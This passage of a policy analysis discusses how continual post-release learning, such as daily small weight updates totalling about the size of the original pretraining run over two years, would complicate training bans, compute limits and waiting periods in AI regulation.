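If models could instead learn cheaply and safely from their work, every model on sale would keep improving each day even under a ban on new training runs. Experiments so far have not achieved this over long series of updates. If a company updated its model daily with 0.14% as many tokens as the original pretraining, the share used in the OLMo 2 news update, the updates would total 102% of the original run after two years. No single update would look like training a new model, but together they would match, relative to the original run, about as much further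 pretraining as Moonshot AI used to produce Kimi K2.5.

Daily learning would probably improve a model less than a single large training run of the same size, but the model's abilities would no longer stay fixed during a two-year pause.

Regulators would have to choose between two unattractive versions of the rules. They could ban all changes to weights, but models would then go out of date and miss out on what they might have learned from use. Customers would dislike that, and small violations would be hard to catch, especially if each customer had a private copy of the model. Or regulators could permit learning from use and limit its computing, but they would then have to count updates that run on the same servers as ordinary requests. Limits on research computing, of the kind Lifland wants, would have the same difficulty.

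Waiting periods would also be hard to apply to a model that improves a little every day. Amodei's proposal starts the wait when a company has a new model with significantly greater abilities, but with gradual improvement there is no single day when that happens. A regulator could start the wait once the model had changed enough from an older version, but would first need a reliable way to measure the change.

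If models could learn cheaply after release, a pause in training could also be easier to accept. A company that can keep its products current and teach them how each customer works loses less by postponing its next pretraining run, though it would still have to worry about rivals that kept training.
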